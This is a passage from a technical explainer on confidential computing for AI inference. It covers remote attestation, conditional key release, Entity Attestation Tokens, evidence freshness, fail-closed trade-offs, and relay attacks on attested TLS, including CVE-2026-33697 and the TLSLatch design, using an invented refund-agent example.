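2. The key server replies with a nonce.
3. The program passes the nonce to the CPU and the GPU. Each puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it. The CPU's report also covers the temporary public key.
4. The program sends the key server both reports, the manufacturers' certificates and the log of measurements.
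5. The key server forwards all of this to the verifier, along with the nonce it sent.
6. The verifier compares the evidence with its policy and returns a signed result.
7. The key server applies its own policy to the result. If the result is acceptable, it encrypts the secrets with the temporary public key and sends them.
8. The program decrypts the secrets inside the protected memory, and the virtual machine unlocks its disk.

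The operator's network carries these messages, so the operator can copy them, but the copied secrets are useless without the private half of the temporary key, which never leaves the protected memory. The virtual machine should check the key server's certificate before step 4, because an impostor could otherwise collect the evidence and send back its own keys.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the same kind of release for a model's weights. It also explains a common refinement called envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the key server, encrypts the first. The virtual machine sends the encrypted first key with its evidence to the key server, which decrypts the key, re-encrypts it with the temporary public key, and returns it. The hundreds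 of gigabytes of weights can stay on the operator's disk while only a short key is sent.

### What the verifier checks

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a preprint, lists three checks, on the signature, the measurement and the nonce. A machine with faulty old firmware or an open debugger could pass all three, so the refund company's verifier needs a longer list:

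1. It follows the certificates from the key that signed the report up to the manufacturer's root key. Until this succeeds, the rest of the report could be anybody's invention.
2. It checks that the manufacturer has not revoked any of those certificates. A manufacturer might revoke one after someone extracts a chip's signing key.
3. It compares the firmware's security version with the minimum in the policy.
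4. It compares the nonce in the report with the one the key server sent.
5. It checks that debugging is off on both the CPU and the GPU.
6. It recalculates the register values from the log and compares the measurements with the reference values.

The result can be a plain yes or no, or a grade. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes four grades from a current Internet-Draft: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated. "None" means that the verifier makes no statement about the machine, so a key server that refuses only contraindicated machines would release a payment credential to a machine graded "none".

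A graded result lets the key server release some secrets and hold back others. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of partial trust that permits a monetary transaction only up to a limit. The refund company could give a server with slightly outdated firmware a credential that authorizes refunds of no more than 20 each. The payment service has to enforce that limit because the company has less reason to rely on the server.

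### An evidence token

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is a common format for evidence and verifiers' results. Its specification, RFC 9711, is a Proposed Standard, the entry level of the IETF's standards track. It therefore has more standing than the informational RFC 9334 and much more than an individual Internet-Draft.

An invented token for the refund agent might contain the following, with the measurements shortened:

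```
{
  "eat_nonce":    "q7Vd0sLk3Zp9XeTt2uHbAw",
  "ueid":         "AX9kPq2LmT7vRw4ZcN8sYhE",
  "oemid":        99999,
  "swname":       "refund-agent",
  "swversion":    ["4.2.0"],
  "dbgstat":      "disabled-since-boot",
  "measurements": [[258, "o2VtZWRpYQ..."]]
}
```

The sender signs these fields. "eat_nonce" is the key server's nonce, which must contain at least 64 bits of randomness so that nobody can predict it. "ueid" is a device's permanent serial number, which the key server can look up in a list of the servers the company rents. "oemid" identifies the hardware's manufacturer. "swname" and "swversion" label the software. "measurements" holds the hashes, after a number that identifies their format. The verifier should judge the software by the hashes, because an altered build can carry the same name and version as the approved one.

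"dbgstat" gives the debug status, for which Lundblade and colleagues define five levels: enabled, disabled now, disabled since the device started, disabled permanently for everyone except the manufacturer, and disabled permanently for everyone. "Disabled now" would be too weak for the refund agent, because someone could have attached a debugger an hour ago and altered the running program.

The general format has no mandatory fields, and recipients ignore fields they do not recognize. A policy that rejects only tokens whose debug status is "enabled" will therefore accept a token with no debug status. The policy should require the field and list the acceptable values. A server's token can also contain a smaller token for each component, and the debug status of one does not carry over to another, so a verifier cannot conclude from the CPU's status that debugging is off on the GPU.

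Intel and AMD processors sign reports in their own binary layouts, so the refund company may never receive its CPU evidence as an EAT. It is more likely to receive an EAT from a verifier that has translated the chip's report into a result. Two products that exchange EATs also need a profile, which is an agreement on the fields and signature methods they use.

### The passport and the background check

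The refund company's server sends its evidence to the key server, which forwards it to the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, because an employer similarly asks an applicant's former employers about the applicant. In their passport model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it can present to several relying parties, as a traveller shows one passport at several borders.

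| | Passport model | Background-check model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The server can fetch the result in advance, so each relying party has little to check | Each relying party waits while the verifier judges the evidence |
| Privacy | The relying party receives the result without the evidence, and the verifier need not learn where the server uses it | The relying party may be able to read the evidence, and the verifier learns which relying party is asking |
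| Dependence on the verifier | Existing results still work during an outage until they expire, but so do results the verifier would no longer issue | An outage stops new checks immediately, but a change of policy also takes effect immediately |

Evidence can describe a machine in detail, so its privacy matters. An attacker who learns that a server runs vulnerable firmware can choose an attack to suit it. A permanent serial number also lets different relying parties recognise the same device, which is a bigger concern for somebody's phone than for a rented server. Birkholz and colleagues mention Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is.

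*Remote Attestation*, documentation from the language model company Cohere, describes both routes in one product, Model Vault Encrypted. In this product, the customer withholds data instead of a key. A proxy program on the customer's side forwards requests, and it checks the servers before sending them any prompts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a research prototype whose client likewise checks an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 before sending a message.

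On AMD SEV-SNP servers, Cohere's proxy does a background check. Each time it fetches the server's encryption key, it sends a new nonce and receives the raw evidence. It checks the CPU evidence itself and relies on NVIDIA's verification service for the GPU evidence. An Intel TDX server instead obtains a passport, a signed token that is valid for only a few minutes, from Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority. The proxy checks Intel's signature and the measurements in the token. In both cases, the proxy refuses the connection if the evidence does not match the policy.

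Intel therefore checks the evidence on the TDX route, while on the AMD route the customer's own machine checks everything except the GPU evidence. Intel also offers customers proof that the parts of its service that issued a token were running unmodified code in SGX enclaves. That proof could expose a rogue administrator at the service, but it could not protect a customer from Intel itself, since Intel also makes the hardware that signs the proof.

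The refund company has one key server and runs its own verifier, so it has little reason to use passports. It can put both on one machine, which removes a network connection that could fail. If the agent later had to prove itself to fifty partner shops, a passport would mean that no shop had to run a verifier or contact one for every connection, but all fifty would depend on whoever issued the passport.

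### Showing that evidence is fresh

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that evidence is recent. The simplest to understand is a timestamp. The server includes the time in its signed evidence, and the verifier accepts the evidence if

time judged − time signed < permitted age.

The two clocks must roughly agree, and the permitted age must allow for the difference between them. The server's clock must also be trustworthy, but many TEEs only have access to a clock outside the protected region. An operator who sets the refund server's clock a day ahead could record evidence today that looks fresh tomorrow.

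A nonce avoids this because the verifier can use its own clock. If it sent the nonce at 12:00:00 and judged the evidence at 12:00:02, the hardware signed the evidence during those two seconds. The measurements inside may be older, so a careful verifier also asks how long the server waited between measuring and signing. It then checks that

(time judged − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time measured) < permitted age.

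The first bracket uses the verifier's clock and the second uses the server's, so the two clocks need not agree. If the refund server measured a program six hours before it signed the evidence, the measurement is at most six hours and two seconds old, and it would fail a policy with a one-hour limit. The second bracket is reliable only if the server measures the interval correctly and approved software reports it accurately. Nonces also require an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier has to store each nonce until it is used or expires.

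An epoch identifier is a value that a central distributor sends to everyone at regular intervals, such as every ten minutes. Each server includes the latest identifier in its evidence, and the verifier accepts that identifier and perhaps the one before it. Only the distributor needs a clock, and the verifier doesn't have to remember a separate value for each server, which helps when there are thousands of machines. But everyone depends on timely delivery. An attacker who can alter the identifiers could keep everyone in the same epoch forever. Signing the identifiers prevents alteration, and numbering them exposes missing ones. Neither prevents an attacker from delaying them, and a verifier still in an old epoch will accept old evidence.

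The refund agent requests its keys only when it starts, so a nonce is the obvious choice, since the extra message it requires adds almost no overhead. With any of these methods, the server's state can change right after the hardware signs, which is a reason to repeat the check.

### Why withholding a key enforces the verdict

If the refund server already held its payment credential and the verifier only logged a warning when a check failed, the agent could pay refunds until somebody read the log and acted on it. An automatic stop instruction would be little better, because the operator controls the machine that has to execute it.

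An operator without the key cannot decrypt the model or the customer records, whatever software it installs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an encrypted model as inert until it reaches a TEE that has passed attestation. Withholding the key therefore prevents decryption without relying on any software on the machine that failed attestation.

This holds only if the failed machine cannot get the secret elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup of the weights can defeat their protection. Control of the key server matters just as much, because anybody who can edit its release policy can permit a release to themselves. The white paper considers three places for it:

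- A key service from the cloud that also runs the model is the most convenient, and it may already be able to check evidence. But the cloud operator could bypass its policy, and so could an intruder with the customer's administrator account.
- A key server on the model owner's own machine keeps the cloud operator out. The owner then has to build it securely, protect its network connection and write software that checks evidence correctly, which is easy to get wrong.
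- A key server inside the TEE can generate the key there and never let it leave. Some TEEs have no lasting storage, however, so an enclave that keeps the key only in memory has to stay on all the time.

The refund company distrusts its cloud operator, so it needs a key server outside the cloud. The white paper also recommends logging each use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key server offline until somebody needs it. An agent that crashes at night then couldn't restart until that server came back online.

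Once the company has released a decryption key, it cannot take the key back from the server's memory, and it should assume that a compromised server has already used the key. Releasing a payment credential is easier to recover from, because the payment service can cancel the credential.

### NVIDIA's and Anthropic's designs

NVIDIA's reference architecture for confidential containers builds this exchange from mostly open-source parts. *Attestation with Trustee* documents the open-source project behind it, Confidential Containers, and describes two programs inside the virtual machine. The Attestation Agent collects the hardware evidence, and the Confidential Data Hub requests the secrets. Trustee is a set of three services outside the virtual machine. The Key Broker Service conditionally releases secrets, the Attestation Service checks the evidence, and the Reference Value Provider Service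 manages the expected measurements. If the refund company used Trustee, the Key Broker Service would be its key server and the Attestation Service its verifier.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a container must pass this check before it can download encrypted software images or open sealed secrets. Three policies are easy to confuse. The first determines whether the evidence is acceptable, and the second determines which secrets an accepted machine may receive. The third limits the commands the host can send to the software managing the container, and NVIDIA advises users to include it in what the hardware measures. If the refund company left it out, the operator could loosen the policy without changing the evidence.

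NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.0.0 as the first release for general use and as a "validated deployment model", meaning a tested blueprint that the customer has to install and run. NVIDIA also offers a quickstart for trying out Trustee, but warns against using it in production because it involves no TEE, produces no real hardware evidence and releases no secrets to a workload. By default, Trustee sends GPU evidence to the Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA hosts, so a company that runs its own Trustee still needs that service unless it changes the setting.

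Anthropic's design is at an earlier stage. The white paper with Pattern Labs gives general principles, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines a system the company was working on. Most of the software that runs the model would be untrusted and could change often. A small trusted program, the loader, would run in a separate virtual machine, decrypt the weights and the user's data, and pass them to the accelerator. It would accept only programs signed by an internal build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. A TPM would record the loader's start-up, and a key server would release decryption keys only after checking the record.

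A user's words would be readable on another server as well as in the loader. That server decrypts each request, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again, and Anthropic's description does not cover its security. Anthropic also states that the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they are, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. A refund company that distrusts its cloud operator could not accept that condition.

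Anthropic called its white paper a sketch of early research and did not announce a service. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on an open system for the same purpose, describes the white paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others can deploy. It contrasts the white paper with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which is in use. Cohere's documentation describes a product, but the security claims are Cohere's own.

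### Four failures

If the operator has not updated the CPU's firmware, the certificates and the agent's measurements can all be correct while the firmware version is too low. The operator may be slow to update, or an attacker may want to use a flaw that the update fixes, and the company cannot tell which from the evidence. It can allow a short grace period for routine updates, but it should refuse the old version immediately if the flaw lets an attacker read protected memory. An attacker can similarly exploit a retired build if its reference value is still on the list, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

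Replayed evidence has a valid signature and the right measurements, but an old nonce. Sokolov used an emulated TPM to test whether a verifier would reject it. The verifier accepted a good report with a new nonce and rejected the same report when he replayed it against another nonce. When he changed the value that represented the model's hash, the signature and nonce were still valid, but the comparison with the reference value failed. The experiment shows that the messages work as intended, but it did not test any hardware, and Sokolov's verifier did not check the manufacturer's certificates or the firmware version.

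A debugger left on can be harder to spot. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP report the debug setting in a separate field from the launch measurement, so an approved build in debug mode still has the approved hash. A verifier that compares only hashes would pass it, and the operator could use the debugging functions to read the payment credential. Developers need debug mode for testing, and a common mistake is to let test machines use the production key server for convenience. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, somebody can probably also decrypt them outside the TEE. The company should give its developers a separate key server with worthless test keys.

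When the verifier is unreachable, the key server gets a timeout instead of a signed result. It should record this differently from a refusal, because the remedy is to repair the connection, not investigate the rented server. It should still withhold the keys, as it would after a refusal. Otherwise, an attacker with a machine that would fail the check could get the keys just by blocking the verifier.

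### What failing closed costs

Failing closed means that an agent cannot start while the checking system is down. Suppose the refund agent needs four services to start: the key server, the verifier, NVIDIA's service for the GPU and the CPU maker's service for certificates and revocation lists. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%, of the time. The agent would be unable to start for about 35 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it depended on one such service. Agents that already have their keys keep running, so an outage mainly affects restarts, extra servers and any repeated checks.

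The company can reduce this by keeping local copies of certificates, revocation lists and reference values, and by running a second verifier. Cohere's proxy downloads policies from GitHub but checks their signatures before using them, so Cohere describes GitHub as an "availability dependency rather than a trust dependency". A failure at GitHub can delay a new policy but cannot make the proxy accept a forged one. Local copies can be out of date, however. A revocation list from last week will not include a chip that the manufacturer revoked yesterday, so the company has to decide how old a list may be and refuse to release keys when its copy is older than that.

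A dishonest operator gains little from a check that fails closed, because it could switch the server off anyway. An outsider may gain more, because flooding the verifier with requests can keep new agents from starting without touching the rented servers. A power cut can have a similar effect if a hundred servers restart and request keys at once. If the key server also runs in a TEE and needs another service to release its own keys, the company must make sure the two are not waiting for each other.

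Failing closed is the better choice for the key to the refund company's customer records. A day without automatic refunds would annoy customers and make extra work for employees, who can pay urgent refunds by hand, but if the key server wrongly releases the key, the company may never regain control of those records. A hospital whose agent helps staff find drug doses may decide differently, because an outage could injure a patient. Even so, the hospital does not need to release keys to unchecked machines. It can keep a second, already verified server running, or give staff a printed procedure that works without the agent.

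Some companies will want an emergency override that releases keys without a result from the check. An attacker can use it, perhaps by causing an outage and then pressing a technician to restore service. A safer override would need two people, raise an alarm and release only a limited payment credential. The refund company could then serve some customers while the key to their records stays on the key server.

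## Tying the evidence to the right connection

In the exchange above, a temporary key protects the secrets that the refund company's key server sends to the agent. That key doesn't protect most of the data that reaches the agent later. Customers' messages and order records travel over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections.

To verify the agent, a customer's app checks both the refund company's TLS certificate and the hardware evidence. Both checks can pass even if the connection ends at one machine and the evidence comes from another. The customer's message then goes to the machine at the end of the connection, which may have no TEE.

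This can happen without any attacker. Many services put a gateway in front of their servers, and if the gateway ends the TLS connection, it decrypts every message. Evidence from the server behind it doesn't cover the gateway. The preprint *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to avoid this problem. The gateway can pass the connection to the TEE without decrypting it, or the client can encrypt each message a second time so that only the TEE can read it. Alibaba Cloud's confidential model service, CMaaS, uses the second method.

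### How a TLS 1.3 connection begins

TLS 1.3, the current version, starts with an exchange of messages called the handshake. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The client picks a secret random number x and sends the public value X = gˣ, called its key share, in a message named ClientHello. The number g is public.
2. The server picks its own secret number y and returns its key share, Y = gʸ, in a ServerHello.
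3. Each side combines its own secret number with the other's key share. Both arrive at the same shared secret, gˣʸ, which nobody can practically calculate from X and Y alone.
4. Both sides derive handshake traffic keys from the shared secret and the messages so far, and use them to encrypt the rest of the handshake.
5. The server sends its certificate and signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
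6. Each side sends a Finished message, a short code that confirms that both have the same keys and saw the same messages.
7. The two sides encrypt their data with application traffic keys, which they also derive from the shared secret and the handshake.

A company may use a certificate's private key for months, and a thief who copies the key can impersonate the server on new connections. The thief still cannot read a connection between the customer and the real server, because that connection's traffic keys depend on the numbers x and y, which are new each time.

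### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, sorts designs by whether the hardware signs the evidence before, during or after the handshake. It compares the three options and collects opinions on them from members of SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport), the IETF working group on the subject. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, favours attestation after the handshake and has helped to write a proposal for it.

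With attestation before the handshake, the server obtains its evidence in advance and presents it when a client connects. Sardar (2025) gives the example of Intel's RA-TLS, which puts the evidence into the server's certificate. Yaroslav Rosomakho, a SEAT participant, points out that this approach requires no change to TLS or to application protocols and lets servers reuse evidence across connections. The drawback is that the evidence may describe the server as it was at any earlier time, because a TEE often has no trusted clock.

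With attestation during the handshake, also called intra-handshake or early attestation, the client sends a nonce in its ClientHello and the server returns evidence with its certificate. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) is an individual draft that proposes such a design. It argues that each side knows the other's security state as soon as the connection opens. The application's code doesn't need to change, and security doesn't depend on application programmers getting the check right.

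Supporters also claim that early attestation saves an exchange of messages, but this matters little if the evidence is slow to obtain. Markus Rudy measured the delay on Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems that attests during the handshake. Opening a TLS connection and receiving the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel TDX, where checking the evidence took another 340. A plain network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds. These are preliminary figures from one test lab, and Rosomakho replied that the extra exchange may matter more between continents. Rudy also found failures hard to diagnose, because a TLS error message has little room to explain why evidence failed.

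With attestation after the handshake, the two sides open an ordinary TLS connection and then exchange evidence through it. They can derive a value from the connection's secrets and have the hardware sign it, which ties the evidence to that connection. This requires no changes to TLS, the evidence can cover what the agent loaded after connecting, and the client can ask for new evidence without reconnecting. Sardar lists Google, Microsoft and SCONE, a confidential-computing platform, as users of this approach. The client must send nothing sensitive until the evidence passes verification, and the application, or a proxy in front of it, must enforce this. Rosomakho notes that a sudden delay after a connection opens can disrupt a live stream more than a slow start would.

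### Diversion and relay attacks

In a diversion attack, the client's connection goes to a compromised machine instead of the intended server. SC Magazine UK traces the problem to evidence that describes a server's software but not which server it is. Suppose the refund company accepts any AMD server that runs the approved build. An attacker who has broken the protection on one such server could redirect customers to it, and the evidence would match the connection because both belong to the wrong machine. The company can prevent this by also checking the machine's identity, for example against a list of the chips in its rented servers. Some IETF participants have asked how a client would get a reliable list.

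In a relay attack, the evidence comes from the right machine, but the connection ends at another one. A nonce does not stop this, because the attacker can pass it on to the genuine server and collect fresh evidence. A list of approved chips does not help either, since the evidence names an approved chip, so relays need a separate defence.

### Seven ways to bind evidence during the handshake

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet examined relay attacks in a peer-reviewed paper accepted for ESORICS 2026, a European security conference. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for sequences of messages that break a stated goal. Their model allows for weak hash functions and key exchanges, but the published flaws remain even when both are strong.

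Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, which is another individual Internet-Draft and not a standard. It was written by a larger group that includes two of the finders. The analysis covers seven choices of what the hardware signs along with its measurements.

| What the hardware signs | Products and drafts that use it |
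|---|---|
| The random value in the client's ClientHello | None listed in the September draft |
| A separate nonce that the client sends for attestation | None listed |
| The early exporter, a value that both sides derive at the start of the handshake | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| The nonce and the early exporter | None listed |
| The nonce and the server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a test implementation by the Confidential Computing Consortium, and an updated specification from Meta |
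| The nonce, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier draft on early attestation |

In slides from April, Sardar (2026) put Meta's system in the first row and noted that its evidence was not fresh. The September draft refers to an "updated spec", which suggests that Meta has since changed the design.

Sardar and colleagues tested each choice against three goals. The evidence should match the shared secret gˣʸ, the client's handshake traffic key, and the client's application traffic key, which encrypts the customer's messages. Each goal is stricter than the one before it, so a design that achieves the last achieves all three. They report that all seven choices are insecure and that none ties the evidence to the application traffic key. They suspect that early attestation alone cannot tie the two together. A likely reason is that the application traffic keys depend on the server's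 Finished message, which the server sends after its certificate and evidence.

None of the seven choices includes a secret that only the client and server share. An attacker can pass on a nonce and copy a public key. In a handshake without a key agreed in advance, the early exporter depends only on the ClientHello, which anyone on the network can read.

The model covers only the case where a server proves itself to a client, and it leaves out connections that start from a previously agreed key. The researchers began with a version in which diversion attacks were already fixed, to show that relay attacks would remain.

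### What an attacker needs

Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute on shared data, shows how an attack can succeed even when the evidence covers the server's public key. *TLS and TEEs*, by the platform's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how the server creates a new certificate key for every connection and hashes the public half together with the client's nonce, and how the processor then signs the hash. A genuine TEE therefore generated that key for this client. But an attacker who obtains the private half can sign a handshake that uses the attacker's own key share. The client sees the right key, the right nonce and genuine evidence, and then encrypts its data with traffic keys that the attacker knows.

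This protection depends on the private key never leaving the TEE. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says an attacker could get the key through physical access or advanced attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour. Sardar and colleagues argue that an attacker may not have to break the hardware, because the software that generates the key could use poor random numbers, or two copies of one virtual machine could generate the same key. They cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, but they do not claim that it exposed a key in any of these products.

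### CVE-2026-33697 and the products named

The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The score reflects serious consequences, but also high attack complexity and a need for local access. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of the record, lists only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel processors. The people who found the flaw say their result also applies to other products, and several vendors have published their own advisories.

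| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The finders report the flaw to a vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | The finders inform the IETF |
| 27 February 2026 | The vendor announces the flaw publicly |
| 23–26 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory, and the CVE entry follows |
| 22–23 July 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's test implementation moves to an archive, and the authors of an earlier draft on early attestation withdraw it |
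| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast, with a score of 7.4 |
| 16 August 2026 | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories, each with a score of 9.1 |
| 3–6 September 2026 | Privasys, another vendor, publishes seven advisories and moves two software packages to attestation after the handshake |

Sardar and colleagues count fourteen published entries against early attestation, but they are not fourteen separate cases of the same fault. Three describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different catalogues. An Edgeless Systems advisory from August, rated critical, concerns a different fault, in which generated policies don't detect some substituted software images. One of the 9.1 severity scores comes from a mistake in Cocos AI's verifier, which could accept AMD evidence with the binding field left empty.

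They also compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware, such as 5.3 for BadRAM, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores don't support this conclusion well, because the relay attack on Cocos AI needs a stolen key, and someone may steal that key through a hardware attack with a lower score.

### The replies and the SEAT debate

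Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding. They write that their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but that a design should not depend entirely on one assumption. They report that none of the four implementations they compare, including their own, achieves even the weakest of the three goals. They plan to adopt a fix from the researchers who made the finding. The fix changes the server's handshake signature so that the evidence matches the handshake traffic key. They also plan to look into post-handshake attestation later.

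In a July advisory, Edgeless Systems said that Contrast's attestation is susceptible to relay attacks. In September, Sardar and colleagues still classed Contrast as vulnerable, along with Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the problem. Sardar and colleagues think such reviews can miss subtle flaws because they often lack formal analysis.

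Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research breaks one way of binding evidence to a connection, not the hardware root of trust. This agrees with the published analysis. However, Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a product that he says already avoids the flaw.

Sheffer and colleagues argue that early attestation can be made safe. In the July version of their draft, the hardware signs a value derived from the handshake messages, to which both sides contribute randomness, along with the server's public key. They write that this prevents replay and relay attacks, but that the design's security properties still need formal validation. Sardar and colleagues answer that a value derived without a shared secret cannot prevent relay attacks.

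The two sides disagree mainly about the server's private key. Sheffer and colleagues require it to stay inside the TEE and recommend an ordinary certificate as a second check, while Sardar and colleagues want the evidence to remain useful after the key leaks. Sheffer and colleagues' draft also permits the TLS software to run outside the TEE as long as the private keys stay inside. The refund company should not run it there, because the TLS software would then decrypt customers' messages outside the TEE.

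The disagreement is fairly narrow. Sardar and four of the five people who wrote the competing draft previously worked together on a research design called TLS+RA, which ties evidence to the shared secret but requires changes to the TLS software. SEAT's charter makes such a design hard to standardise because it allows the group to define extensions to TLS but not to change existing messages or how TLS derives its keys. Sardar argues that early attestation cannot be made secure for confidential computing within those limits.

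Attestation after the handshake has not been fully examined either. The November 2025 minutes in the IETF's *SEAT* record describe its formal analysis as work in progress. In an April 2026 talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said the analysis of his own proposal was still under way. Sheffer and colleagues' draft was on the group's agenda in July 2026 as an individual submission. A company building on either proposal now should expect it to change.

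### What endpoint substitution requires

Gu and colleagues ask what an attacker must have to read a customer's message while the service appears to work normally. They call the outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. The client accepts the attacker's endpoint and sends its request. The attacker reads it, forwards it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer, so a customer asking for a refund would still get one. The attack succeeds if

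the client accepts the endpoint ∧ the client sends the secret ∧ the attacker recovers it,

where ∧ means "and".

The analysis uses three resources. T is the ability to pass the identity check, for instance with a stolen certificate key. R is access to a running TEE that the client's policy accepts. B is a copy of the secret on which the evidence relies to show who can receive the data. Gu and colleagues identify two combinations that are each sufficient:

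- **T ∧ R ⇒ success.** The attacker passes the identity check and uses a live TEE to produce acceptable evidence, in an arrangement that still lets the attacker read the request. If the refund company's customers accepted any genuine TEE whatever software it ran, an attacker could rent one and install a program that copies messages.
- **T ∧ R₀ ∧ B ⇒ success.** R₀ stands for an ordinary computer without a TEE. The attacker passes the identity check, copies the receiving secret out of the genuine TEE and uses it elsewhere, while the genuine evidence still applies.

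Many designs use the same key for the certificate and as the secret that the evidence covers. Stealing that key gives an attacker both T and B, so T ∧ R₀ is enough and the evidence adds no further barrier. The paper's designs differ in whether they share a key in this way and in how long a stolen secret remains useful.

| Design | Secret the attacker must copy | Does stealing the certificate key provide it? | How long the copy is useful |
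|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with a certificate from an outside authority | The certificate key | Yes | As long as the key stays in use |
| Alibaba's CMaaS | The server's key for agreeing on message keys | No | Until the operator renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server's key for decrypting requests | No | Until Apple renews it |
| TLS+RA | The server's secret number y | No | One connection |
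| TLSLatch | The server's secret number y | No | One connection |

Messages can also be exposed in ways other than these two combinations. For example, an attacker who steals the keys of an honest connection can read its messages without substituting anything. The analysis assumes that nobody can forge evidence and that the client verifies it correctly.

### How TLSLatch holds data back

TLSLatch is Gu and colleagues' own design. It ties the evidence to the server's key share without changing the application, its certificate or the TLS software. The hardware signs a hash

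b = H(server role, group, Y),

where "group" identifies the mathematical setting in which the two sides calculate their key shares. Because Y is new for each connection, evidence from one connection does not fit another.

1. The client sends its ClientHello. A small program on the client's machine, the gate, lets this message through and holds back everything the client sends after it.
2. The server replies with Y. A program in the confidential virtual machine, the observer, sees the reply leave and matches it to an active connection on that machine.
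3. The observer asks the processor to sign b with the measurements. It accepts only key shares it has seen itself, so an outsider cannot submit one and ask for evidence about it.
4. The client calculates b from the Y it received and checks the evidence against its policy. Meanwhile, the TLS software checks the certificate as usual.
5. If the evidence passes, the gate releases the client's Finished message and any waiting data, and stops handling that connection's traffic. If the evidence fails, the gate drops the data.

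A thief with the certificate key must either send a new key share or forward the genuine Y. No evidence exists for a new key share. If the thief forwards Y, the evidence passes, but the thief cannot derive the traffic keys without knowing y. The thief can still relay encrypted messages, as any network does.

Gu and colleagues give a pen-and-paper proof of this for an attacker who has the certificate key and controls the network, but they do not report a check with a tool like ProVerif. The proof assumes that y stays inside the TEE and that the operating system, the TLS software and the observer all work correctly, so the refund company would have to measure all three. It also assumes that the attacker has no TEE that both passes the policy and reveals messages. The proof therefore does not cover the T ∧ R combination, and the company still needs a strict policy on software and machines.

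TLSLatch requires a full handshake for every connection. Clients must turn off session resumption, which shortens later handshakes, and early data, which a client can send before the server replies. The TLS connection must also end inside the confidential virtual machine. If the refund company's gateway decrypts traffic, the company cannot use TLSLatch until it changes the gateway to forward that traffic without decrypting it.

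### The measured cost of TLSLatch

The test server ran in a confidential virtual machine on a processor from the Chinese company Hygon, with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Gu and colleagues connected to it from Linux, Windows and macOS over a fast local network. They compared TLSLatch with ordinary TLS, TLS+RA, CMaaS and TNG, an open-source gateway that carries traffic through an attested tunnel. They adapted the other attested designs to Hygon's hardware.

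With TLSLatch, a 1 KB request took 6.09 milliseconds on Linux, 13.04 on Windows and 10.53 on macOS, which is 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than with ordinary TLS. TLS+RA, tested only on Linux, took 6.10 milliseconds. TLSLatch took 56.9 to 65.5% less time than TNG when the application ran its own TLS connection inside TNG's tunnel. CMaaS was faster than TLSLatch on small requests because it reused a key it had already set up.

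TLSLatch had an advantage on large transfers because its gate stops handling the data once the evidence passes. Sending 64 MB took only 0.4 to 4.6% longer than with ordinary TLS. TLSLatch finished the same transfers in 43.8 to 82.4% less time than CMaaS, which encrypts and encodes all the data a second time. TLSLatch's overhead also stayed small when the researchers added up to about 100 milliseconds of network delay to simulate distance.

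The processor took about 3.4 milliseconds to produce each report, and the prototype produced them one at a time, so it could handle at most just under 300 new connections a second. In the test with 64 simultaneous requests, TLSLatch handled 271 a second and TLS+RA handled 291. The refund company should not expect the same figures on other hardware. Rudy's times for AMD and Intel came from different software and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a customer on TDX might wait about a second for the gate to open.

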